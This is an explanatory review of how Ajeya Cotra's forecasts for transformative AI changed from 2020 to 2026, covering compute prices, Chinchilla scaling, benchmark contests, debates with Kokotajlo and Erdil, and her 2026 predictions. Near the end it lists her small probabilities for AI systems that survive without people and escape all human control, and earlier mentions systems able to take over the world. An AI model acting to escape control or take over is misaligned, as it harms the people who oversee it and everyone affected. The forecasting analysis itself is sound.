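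Cotra shortened the horizon because she had come to doubt that the first transformative models would need this ability. A model that speeds up AI research can do work that closely resembles its training data, and there is a lot of programming data. She listed public code, companies' internal code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes and datasets built for the purpose, some from the output of slightly smaller models. She also thought that code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its result.

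Machine learning also has a well-defined set of things to try. Models could test many small changes to a network's design, to the measure of error it learns to reduce, or to the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Cotra still expected AI systems to eventually learn much more efficiently, but probably after less efficient coding models had already accelerated AI research enormously.

A commenter agreed that this sort of search could produce substantial progress but doubted that it would be explosive. The commenter thought the small improvements might run out, and that getting from better AI research to automated science might require a new learning algorithm, which is harder to find by trying variations. Cotra's points about code are good reasons to expect capable programming models, but they don't establish how much progress such models could make before a new idea was needed.

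### GPT-N as a separate anchor

In 2020, even Cotra's neural network anchor with the lowest compute requirement assumed more training compute than a language model needs. Its horizon had a midpoint of about 32 subjective seconds, compared with about one second for a pure language model, which raises the estimate from roughly 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

In 2022 she put significant weight on the lower figure. Her new anchor, which she called GPT-N after OpenAI's series of language models, is the compute needed to scale such a model up to roughly the size of a brain. The estimate would still hold if developers also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, provided this took many orders of magnitude less data than the original training. Cotra thought TAI would most likely be developed this way.

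She had thought of this possibility in 2020 but had not given it much prominence. It seemed more important once she lowered the bar for TAI, because the lower bar made short horizons more plausible in general. Her three most important changes are therefore not independent. Someone who doubts that automating AI research is enough has much less reason to accept the shorter horizon or GPT-N.

### Progress that responds to investment

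Cotra admitted that she had not put much thought into the 2020 report's trends for algorithms, hardware prices and spending. In 2022 she wanted the rate of progress to depend on how much people invest in research. She reasoned that if AI makes money before it becomes transformative, companies will want to spend more on chip and software research than past trends suggest, so chips and software should improve faster. Early AI systems might also do some of this research, adding more effort than companies could by hiring people.

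This change speeds up the trends but does not change the compute requirement. It also makes the forecast depend on how soon AI becomes profitable. Cotra was somewhat surprised that language models had so few commercial uses that reliably added value by 2022, and she counted this as a reason for longer timelines. Technology companies had also lost much of their market value that year. Hadshar quotes her as saying that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 now seemed a little less likely than when she wrote the report. New findings about how much data large models need also made her forecast somewhat later. Overall, she judged these reasons much weaker than the ones for shorter timelines.

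A commenter had heard that newer data suggested algorithms became twice as efficient every year, and asked whether Cotra still assumed it took two and a half years. She expected algorithms to improve faster because more money and AI labour would go into the research, but none of her changes simply replaced the old trend with a faster measured one.

### The price of compute in 2020

Cotra's last change corrected an error in the starting point. She had estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Hadshar gives her three reasons for thinking this was too low:

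- She had used the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2018. The A100, which replaced it in late 2020, delivered two to three times as much computing power per dollar.
- She had used the rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies paid two to three times less.
- She had assumed that training used about a third of a chip's theoretical speed. By 2022 developers seemed to be reaching about half.

She took the middle of each range, multiplied 2.5 by 2.5 by 1.5, and got nearly ten (9.4). The low ends give 6 and the high ends 13.5. She said a third was in line with what developers achieved when she wrote the report. The last factor therefore reflects improvement since then, and arguably should not count as an error about 2020. Without it, the correction is about sixfold.

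The report already mentioned the A100. A technical adviser had told Cotra that it was substantially more powerful than the V100, and she used this to support her assumption about how fast prices would fall, but not to update the starting price.

The tenfold error moves the forecast less than its size suggests. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, a 9.4-fold fall takes 3.2 halvings, or about eight years. But developers' budgets are also growing and their algorithms are improving, so under the original assumptions developers would have made up the difference much sooner.

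The relevant rate is the growth of effective compute, which is the physical compute a developer can afford multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten puts the algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed at about 30% a year. If prices also halve every two and a half years and budgets double every two, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year, and the correction brings TAI forward by two and a half years. At 3.6-fold a year, it brings TAI forward by less than two:

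ln 9.4 / ln 3.6 ≈ 1.75 years.

This is consistent with Cotra's list of reasons, which is roughly in order of importance and puts the correction last, after the continued success of scaling and some surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks. Changes to the compute requirement can bring the date forward by more. If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, cutting the horizon from three hours to 30 seconds brings the date forward by more than six years, making the model a tenth of the size by nearly five, and cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one second by about four. These figures compare single scenarios, and Cotra only changed the probabilities she gave such scenarios, so her median moved by less than their sum.

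The corrected price was much closer to later data. It implied about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, compared with 4 × 10¹⁷ in the original projection. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives an Epoch AI estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for the best chips then available, already slightly above Cotra's corrected figure for 2025.

Hadshar also ran the model with her own preferred inputs, leaving only the compute requirement unchanged. She assumed cheaper compute than Cotra's correction implied and faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed, but slower growth in spending. The probability that somebody could afford to train TAI by 2050 rose from about 46% to 53%, still below the 60% that Cotra gave in 2022.

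### Objections to the shape of the forecast

Several readers worked out the yearly probabilities Cotra's numbers imply. She had said the real probabilities would vary within each period, so the last column below gives only averages.

| Period | Probability that TAI arrives in it | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | about 2.5% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3% |
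| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.75% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1% |

One reader found the drop in Cotra's probabilities after 2040 surprisingly steep. Her numbers imply that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years, and the reader expected to put that chance much higher. Another reader pointed out that if TAI had not arrived by 2036, the same numbers imply a 23% chance of it arriving in the next four years. The implied annual chance of TAI arriving, if it has not already, falls from about 6% in the late 2030s to about 2% in the 2040s.

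Cotra accepted that the numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but she wasn't sure the shape of her probability curve was a bad sign. Spending on large models was growing quickly from a low level, and each year of that boom made TAI more likely. Without TAI, the boom could not continue indefinitely, because at some point in the 2040s or 2050s developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to spend more. Progress would then slow, and her probability of TAI would rise more slowly.

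The reader agreed that spending growth would slow eventually, but replied that Cotra's numbers make sense only if she was quite sure this would happen around 2040. If the slowdown could come at any time over two decades, the yearly probability, averaged over the possible dates, should decline gradually. The reader seems right. Cotra's explanation supports a fall in the yearly probability at some stage, but not such a sharp one at 2040, since she placed the slowdown in the 2040s or 2050s.

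The dip between 2026 and 2030 is harder to defend. A reader who graphed the forecast suggested lowering the probability for 2026 to 5%, and another proposed moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. Someone else argued that the dip might be justified if compute growth hit limits before 2026, since that would make the years just before 2026 more likely than those just after. Cotra did not use this argument. She said that 10% by 2026 now looked a bit too high and that she was tempted to move the 10% date to 2027 or 2028, though such an intuition could easily change from day to day. Neither correction would affect her median or her probability for 2036.

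Another commenter asked about regulation. Cotra's report did not try to model outside events that stop the normal progress of AI research. Governments could restrict chip factories, which are expensive and easy to find, and a 20-year delay would matter more than most of the inputs she estimated. But the objection applies to both of her forecasts, so it gives no reason to doubt the direction of the change between them.

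### What she planned to do differently

Cotra was unsure how much the change should affect her decisions. Her work since 2020 already suited shorter timelines about as well as longer ones. In theory, Open Philanthropy should now give AI risk more money relative to causes such as biological risk, but it had already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the capacity to find and evaluate enough grants.

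She expected the largest effect to be on how she spoke to people. She planned to be more forceful and less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. She was also considering a strategy that follows from her new picture of TAI. If fairly limited systems can accelerate AI research, they might also do a great deal of safety research in the months or year before anyone builds a system capable of taking over the world. She wasn't sure how realistic this was but wanted to think it through in more detail.

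## How much did the progress of language models drive the 2022 change?

Cotra counted the improvement of language models as developers made them larger as evidence that transformative AI was closer, but she ranked it low among her reasons for revising her forecast. Two other things she had learned about language models seemed to her to point towards a later date.

### From GPT-3 to Minerva

OpenAI released GPT-3 about a month before Cotra finished most of the work on her report. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples. Cotra had already used GPT-3 to set the lower end of the short-horizon anchor in her published forecast, so its release can't explain much of what she changed two years later.

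In the summer of 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. DeepMind announced Gopher, a large language model with 280 billion parameters, that December and the smaller but better Chinchilla in March 2022. Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, in April. On 30 June Google announced Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics.

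Cotra's update came out about a month after Minerva. Stein-Perlman linked to it almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than seven months before GPT-4, so neither influenced it.

### Deep learning did not hit a wall

In her 2020 model, Cotra already put an 80% chance on the methods of the time producing transformative AI if developers scaled them up with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. Deep learning kept improving with scale over the next two years, as she had expected, so this gave her little reason to change her forecast. But progress could have stalled, and because it didn't, she became modestly more confident that scaling would work.

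A rough calculation shows how little this could add. Suppose that if scaling was eventually going to fail, there was an even chance of a visible stall by 2022, and that if it was going to succeed, there would be no stall. Two years without one would then raise the 80% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 89%.

If Cotra's whole 15% chance of TAI by 2036 depended on scaling, it would rise in proportion to her confidence that scaling works, to just under 17%. Complete certainty that scaling works would raise it to about 19%. She moved to 35%, so most of the increase must have come from other changes, chiefly her lower estimates of how much compute TAI requires.

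### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Her other piece of favourable evidence was that scores on some benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, had risen faster than forecasters predicted. The forecasts came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. As he recounts in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he asked participants to predict the best score any model would have reached by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave probability distributions as well as single estimates.

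| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognition of actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognition of images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

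The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the MATH score was the bigger surprise. The best model had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva came close to the 2025 figure three years early. Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, although he assumed they were right. Someone had told his group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

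The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per year. The platform also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which worked without that limit. In its forecast of MATH scores for 2026, 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, thought a wider distribution might have covered the MMLU result but would very probably still have missed the MATH result.

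There were also reasons not to read too much into the contest. Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts came due, and had it waited one more day, the surprise would have been much smaller. Few models had been tested on MATH when the contest began, and scores on a new benchmark can jump once people start working on it. One commenter gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Performance on altered images also improved more slowly than the forecasters expected.

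*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an earlier analysis, published in July 2021, of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. That analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress. Contest mathematics and exams are probably more informative about transformative AI than the average Metaculus question. Still, two large misses from one forecasting contest are a small sample, and both occurred in the same year and involved models built in similar ways.

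### Why Cotra could not turn the scores into a date

Cotra wrote that the benchmark results should shorten her timelines, but she was unsure by how much, and thought it might be more than she realised. She had based her method on the brain's computation and paid little attention to how impressive existing models were. Comparing a model with an animal of similar computing power would have meant guessing how well mice could program if people had bred them for it for millennia.

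Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. The lifetime anchor, the smallest of Cotra's original anchors, had a median of 10²⁸ FLOP, 4,000 times as much as PaLM used. Her method estimated when developers could afford to train models at that scale, but it didn't predict MATH scores for models so far below it, so a score of 10% in 2022 would have been as compatible with her forecast as 50%.

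She had not followed individual advances closely, and for near-term achievements she would probably have deferred to people with good forecasting records. She mentioned one exception, her prediction that meta-learning would continue to take a lot of compute, which she thought had held. So the clearest test of her framework over those two years gave her no reason to move her forecast earlier.

Other forecasters used the same kind of evidence differently. One had started from Cotra's report but moved to a later date because of worries about data and training environments. The MATH result made this person less confident in those worries and helped bring their median back to about 2050. Another, looking back at two years of progress, put more weight on the lifetime anchor. That fits the evidence into Cotra's framework, but the framework doesn't specify how much a surprising test score should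 raise the probability that TAI needs relatively little compute, so forecasters must judge that themselves.

### Chinchilla and the need for data

Chinchilla gave Cotra evidence for both shorter and longer timelines. It achieved the surprising MMLU score, but the research behind it suggested that the compute requirement in her report was too low.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. To find the best balance, DeepMind trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (pieces of words). It found that a model with twice as many parameters should get twice as much data. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

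DeepMind then tried this on a much larger model. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* explains that the result implied Gopher's training compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been better used to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much data. That model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher on a range of benchmarks.

For her assumption that the data requirement grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, Cotra had relied heavily on an earlier study of scaling. Chinchilla implied that it grows in direct proportion instead. When a model becomes ten times larger, the old rule calls for about 6.3 times as much data and the new one for ten times as much. For a model a thousand times larger, the new rule requires about four times as much data as the old one:

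1,000 / 1,000^0.8 = 1,000^0.2 ≈ 4.

This assumes that the two rules agree at the starting size. Cotra estimated a transformative model's size from the brain, so the new rule left the size unchanged and raised the amount of training. In this example the model needs four times as much compute. If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, as her original assumptions roughly imply, developers can afford it about a year and a half later. The delay is longer if the old rule already set the data too low at the starting size.

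A commenter also worried that developers would run out of text. By one estimate, about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available, while the median transformative model in Cotra's report needed 22 trillion data points, even before Chinchilla raised the requirement. Developers could also use audio, video and human feedback, or use more compute on the data they had, though less efficiently. Another commenter expected researchers to find much better ways of using data now that they had a reason to look, and thought the shortage would seem less important by 2025.

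### Can a cheaper method make the date later?

One reader thought Cotra had drawn the wrong conclusion from Chinchilla. The reader argued that developers could still train models the old way and get the same results, so discovering a better way could only bring transformative AI closer.

Another reader replied that this depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If a transformative model has to be the size of a brain and be trained on the best amount of data for that size, Chinchilla means it needs more training and will arrive later. But Chinchilla also means developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance, so the model could arrive sooner if performance is the requirement. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of compute, so a model trained with less could presumably have matched Gopher.

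The first reader accepted this logic but saw no reason to hold the model's size fixed. A language model can learn from far more text than an animal could ever take in, while an animal can't double the experience it learns from without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have favored larger brains to make up for a lack of data, in which case a much smaller model could match a brain if it had enough to learn from.

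Another commenter, responding to a version of that argument, warned against applying Chinchilla's result to brains. People learn language from far less text than these models do, and from material that parents and teachers put in a helpful order. Even if a small model could make up for its size by training longer, a larger one would learn faster from new information, which may matter more for general intelligence.

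Cotra's conclusion follows if a brain-sized model needs the optimal amount of data, but Chinchilla doesn't show that it does. It shows only that a developer could use the same compute more effectively. A brain-sized model trained on the old amount of data would be as capable as before, so if Cotra had expected that amount to be enough, she had no reason to increase it. Someone forecasting from the performance of existing models would have reason to predict an earlier date based on the same experiment.

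### Few commercial uses

Cotra was also cautious because she had expected language models to be selling better. When a reader asked for examples, she mentioned personal assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding assistants that people liked more than they seemed to like Codex. She thought the lack of such products could mean that the models were less impressive than they had seemed to her, or that turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had believed.

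A commenter suggested that large technology companies were holding back products because a model that produced harmful text could embarrass them. If so, the shortage of products is weaker evidence about what the models could do, but it could still delay their economic effects, and with them the extra investment in chips and research that Cotra now expected profitable AI to attract. Smaller firms had begun to build on GPT-3, including Copysmith, which sold writing software. Another observer thought companies like this were a better guide to the technology's commercial prospects than OpenAI's own early efforts.

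### The part of the revision that language models explain

Of Cotra's seven reasons for shorter timelines, the continued success of scaling came fifth and the benchmark results sixth. The first four were her lower bar for transformative AI, her doubts that efficient learning was necessary, the GPT-N anchor, and faster research in response to investment.

She didn't say what percentage of the change came from each reason. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose by 20 percentage points, and by the calculation above, greater confidence in scaling could account for at most about four. We can't calculate a similar limit for the benchmark results, because she never said how much they moved her. Part of their effect was to offset Chinchilla and the weak demand for language models. On her account, the direct evidence from language models explains a minority of the revision.

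The indirect influence of language models may have been larger. The GPT-N anchor starts from language models, and coding models that automate AI research are easier to imagine once Codex exists. But Cotra had already thought of that anchor in 2020, and she attributed her doubts about efficient learning to thinking harder about what a transformative model had to do. She credited conversations with Shulman, Christiano, Kokotajlo and others for several of the changes. People don't always know what changed their minds, so the models she was watching could have played a larger role than her ranking gives them.

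Cotra did not conclude that the models of 2022 were close to transformative. She guessed there was only about a 15% chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion.

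## How have Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts moved since 2022?

Since 2022, Cotra and Karnofsky have both come to expect powerful AI sooner, but neither seems to have published another full forecast for transformative AI. Cotra has given dates and probabilities for other milestones, most of them narrower. Karnofsky gave one rough number in a forum comment in December 2025.

The choice of milestone can change a forecast by many years. Matthew Barnett made this point in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post in which Yudkowsky asked readers to check his account of Open Philanthropy's history. Cotra's 2020 definition requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year, and Barnett wrote that most economists don't consider even 6% plausible this century. His own median for meeting Cotra's definition was about 2045, and he still thought 2050 was reasonable.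 Someone could agree with him and also expect AI to take over most AI research in the early 2030s.

The table lists the main public statements, starting with each person's earlier forecast. Only forecasts of the same milestone are comparable.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2040 | Mainly a lower bar for what the AI must do |
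| November 2023 | Cotra | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% within 13 years | Language models plus tinkering had become the default route |
| January 2025 | Cotra | Apparently a tenfold acceleration of AI research | 25% by about 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 | Her view was now close to Ryan Greenblatt's |
| January 2026 | Cotra | Near-full automation of AI research and development | 10% by the end of 2026 | None for the number itself |
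| February 2026 | Cotra | As much change as since the hunter-gatherer era | "Pretty good chance" by 2050 | AI would automate all intellectual activity |
| March 2026 | Cotra | Full automation of AI research and development | Still about 10% by the end of 2026 | Faster progress in software, but weak research judgement |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | Over 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | Cotra's report, expert surveys and other methods |
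| December 2025 | Karnofsky | AGI, which he compared with his 2021 numbers for transformative AI | Over 50% by "2031 or so" | None |

### Remote jobs, November 2023

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, hosted a written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, which he published as *AI Timelines*. He asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median forecast was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

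Cotra's answer implies 2036 or 2037. The year before, she had put transformative AI at about 2040, but the new question was about what AI could do, and companies might take years to put such systems to work. Her 2022 forecast depended on AI that could automate most machine-learning research. A system able to do 99% of remote jobs could presumably do that research too, so she probably expected automated AI research somewhat earlier than she had in 2022, though the two medians alone don't show how much earlier.

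Cotra said the biggest adjustment in her updated timelines concerned the route to transformative AI. In 2019 and 2020, she had seen training language models on short tasks, followed by some tinkering, as one of a few possible routes. Others included much more expensive training that would teach a model to learn new skills efficiently. By 2023, the language-model route looked like the default, and she thought the right question was how many more jumps like those between successive GPT models it would take.

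Kokotajlo had assumed that another change mattered more, namely that AI would speed up research before it became transformative, as in a model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson. Cotra replied that the two changes were "entangled updates". As she had argued in 2022, AI that only has to accelerate machine-learning research has less need for the expensive training. The change was one of emphasis, since she had added this route as a new anchor in 2022 and now put it at the centre of her forecast.

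Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on this route and on using compute to forecast it, but they disagreed about how much progress was still needed. Cotra thought language models were still poor at learning from what they encountered during a task. GPT-4 was much better at this than GPT-3 and could learn the rules of a new party game, but she called this ability "quite subhuman" compared with its programming ability. It also behaved erratically when given strange inputs or inputs designed to fool it. She compared this with vision systems for cars, which had seemed good enough in all but rare cases five to ten years earlier, but had since needed larger models and a lot of engineering to become viable.

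Cotra didn't consider either weakness fatal. Developers could, for example, have a model write down what it had learned and look it up later, and its training already contained a great deal about human work. But each fix could take time. She argued that uncertainty about any of these problems makes a timeline longer than four years more likely, because there is little room for it to be shorter. Erdil asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to 20 years. She replied that it wasn't insane to think so, but that there were many more examples of big, difficult societal changes over 20 years than over four.

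Kokotajlo doubted that getting from GPT-4 to an AI remote engineer that thinks ten times as fast as a person would take ten years and 10,000 times as much training compute. Cotra thought that estimate was roughly right, because the extra compute amounted to less than two full GPT generations and because she had repeatedly overestimated since 2020 how well impressive laboratory results would turn into economic value. Kokotajlo objected that those disappointments showed that building products takes time, and were little evidence about whether the systems were capable of the work. He thought an AI company using its own models could skip much of the delay.

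Kokotajlo also believed that an engineer of that kind would make OpenAI's research go about ten times faster. Cotra expected a slower build-up, in which the first such systems would join existing teams, improve themselves and change how the teams worked before the full acceleration arrived. In 2023, developers could still scale up quickly by buying chips that already existed, but within a few years they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that slowdown, while Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards, so her forecast was spread over many more years.

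Erdil's date was much later than Cotra's because he doubted the whole class of models that she treated as her starting point. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it had, he said, he would end up agreeing with Cotra about remote jobs. If it had missed something important, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

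Cotra later said that a small group, including Kokotajlo and Karnofsky, had held more correct views than hers in 2020 about how developers would build transformative AI and how fast the field would move. But she had also expected companies to deliver more powerful products by 2023 than they did. That year's products were about what she had naively pictured for 2021.

### A shorter forecast in January 2025

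Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, returned to the debate in the comments below the dialogue. In 2023 his timelines had been slightly shorter than Cotra's. Since then he had moved about halfway from her position to Kokotajlo's, measured by the geometric mean. For the two medians on remote jobs, four years and 13, the geometric mean is

√(4 × 13) ≈ 7.2 years,

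which is early 2031 if both are counted from the date of the dialogue.

In January 2025 Cotra replied that her timelines were now roughly similar to Greenblatt's, perhaps a year later at the 25% mark and one or two years later at the 50% mark. A reader calculated that this gave her a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The dates are for a milestone Greenblatt had forecast in another post, apparently AI that makes AI research ten times as fast. The reader warned that this milestone was much weaker than the transformative AI of the 2020 report.

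The five-year difference between the medians Cotra gave in 2023 and 2025 therefore doesn't measure how far she moved. But a comparison with Greenblatt shows that she did shorten her timelines. His were slightly shorter than hers at first, and he then shortened them considerably, yet by January 2025 hers were again only a year or two longer than his.

During 2025, Greenblatt pushed back his median for the full automation of AI research by about two years, to early 2034. He reversed course in 2026, after AI agents proved much better than he had expected at large software projects whose results are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Cotra did not say that she had made either change, so his later numbers can't be treated as hers.

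### How her predictions for 2025 fared

Cotra's next test covered a much shorter period. On 13 December 2024, she entered predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey by Sage, a forecasting group. It had five questions about benchmarks, four about the categories OpenAI uses to rate dangerous capabilities, one about AI companies' revenue and one about how much the public cared about AI. She scored her predictions in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

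Cotra had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. About a week after she entered her forecast, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best FrontierMath score rose from about 2% to about 24%. She had also slightly overestimated public interest in AI, and she judged that her forecast of OpenAI's risk ratings had been fine.

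Cotra's largest error was on revenue. Sage asked for annualised revenue, which is December's revenue multiplied by 12, and gave a figure of about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024. Cotra predicted about $17 billion for the end of 2025, and the reported figure was about $30.5 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion. She then concluded that she must have multiplied Sage's starting figure by the growth she expected, so misreading the question would not have changed her forecast.

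The starting figure may have been wrong. A friend who looked into it told her that revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Her forecast implied growth of 17/4.5, or about 3.8-fold, and from the higher base the same growth gives

$6.4 billion × 3.8 ≈ $24 billion.

That would be about a fifth below the reported result, whereas her actual forecast was 44% below it. So if her friend was right and she did forecast by multiplying, the baseline could explain more than half of the error.

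Cotra noticed that she had overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful AI would be, the reverse of the usual mistake. She thought she had made the usual mistake in earlier years, but she had not recorded predictions that would prove it. In 2022 she had counted weak commercial demand as a reason for longer timelines, and in 2023 she was still surprised by how few good products there were. AI revenue in 2025 removes much of that reason. However, models improved less on the benchmarks than she expected, which supports longer timelines.

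These results are weak evidence about her median for transformative AI, because they cover only one year and someone with a median of 2032 could have entered the same numbers as someone with a median of 2050. They do suggest that she was good at short-term forecasts compared with other people. She placed third of 413 participants in a contest on AI developments, which may well have been the Sage survey.

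### Her predictions for 2026

In the same post, dated 14 January, Cotra made forecasts for the end of 2026, several of which extended existing trends. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks, was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169.

Cotra also forecast AI models' time horizons, which are estimated by the research organisation METR. METR times skilled people on programming tasks, and a model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks the model completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at four hours and 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and two more doublings would have brought the record to just over 19 hours. Recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours.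 Her 80th percentile was probably about 40 hours, which would be too long for METR to measure accurately.

Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the December 2025 figure of $30.5 billion. Fivefold growth would give about $150 billion, so either the median or the description was mistaken.

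Cotra made two forecasts about public opinion. She expected the share of Americans who name advancing computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's monthly poll to rise from about 1% to 2%. In another poll, optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 percentage points, and she expected little change, though with a wide range from minus 10 points to plus 8.

Cotra also listed five tasks that AI probably couldn't do in January but would be able to do by December, and five that it probably still wouldn't be able to do by then. She was about 80% confident in each prediction. She expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests but not a wedding for 100, and to make a coherent four-minute video but not a film of over ten minutes that she couldn't easily tell from a festival entry. In mathematics, she expected AI to solve the hardest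 problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but not to write a paper from scratch that a top theoretical journal or conference could publish.

Her less likely predictions say more about her timelines. She gave these probabilities for the end of 2026:

- 10% for near-full automation of AI research and development;
- 5% for a system better than the world's leading expert in every field, at similar speed and cost;
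- 2.5% for AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, including by repairing their own hardware;
- 0.5% for a population of AI systems that had escaped all human control and that even the US military could not stop.

Cotra defined the first as the point when the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and still have its progress on the relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. In January she thought that firing them would basically stop that progress.

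In Cotra's main route to the second milestone, AI reaches the first by automating AI research around the middle of 2026, then improves rapidly. If nearly all of the 5% came from that route, she gave roughly even odds that automation during the year would produce a system better than every human expert by the end of the year. This fits her 2022 view that once AI can do AI research, everything else follows quickly. She also wrote that most likely nothing too crazy would happen in 2026.

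Cotra's interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, appeared on 17 February on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. She contrasted her expectations with those of people who think the next 25 or 50 years will resemble the last. She saw a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. This can't be treated as an update to her earlier 60% for 2050, because it gives no exact probability and describes a much larger change than her original definition of transformative AI. She also discussed the strategy she had begun to consider in 2022, observing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to use AI more and more in their own safety work, according to The Cognitive Revolution's repost, *It's Crunch Time*.

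### "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)"

Cotra gave up one of her January forecasts within two months, in a March 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, roughly two and a half times the previous record.

She did not take the estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and had often guessed how long people would need for them. But METR's set contained 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, and converted a huge game to run on a different system. These projects would take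 a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected.

With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. Her new figure lies between two plausible readings of the recent trend. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the horizon would reach about 80 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every four months, and about 150 if it doubled every three. Her figure depends heavily on the 12-hour estimate, whose confidence interval has a lower end barely above the previous record.

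Another reason Cotra expected long horizons was that longer tasks are usually easier to divide. A person who spends an hour finding the fault behind a failed test can't usefully share the job, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes eight hours has parts, but they affect one another so much that one programmer will probably finish it fastest alone. If an online shop takes a month of work, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page that manages stock, and a written plan helps both. Projects that take several years of labour almost always consist of smaller pieces.

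Cotra compared big software projects to a school test with 100 sums. Each sum takes 30 seconds, so the test takes 50 minutes, but a pupil who can do one sum can do them all. If big software projects are like that, an agent that consistently completes 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage and divide the work, others would do it, and all would keep records so that none had to remember the whole project.

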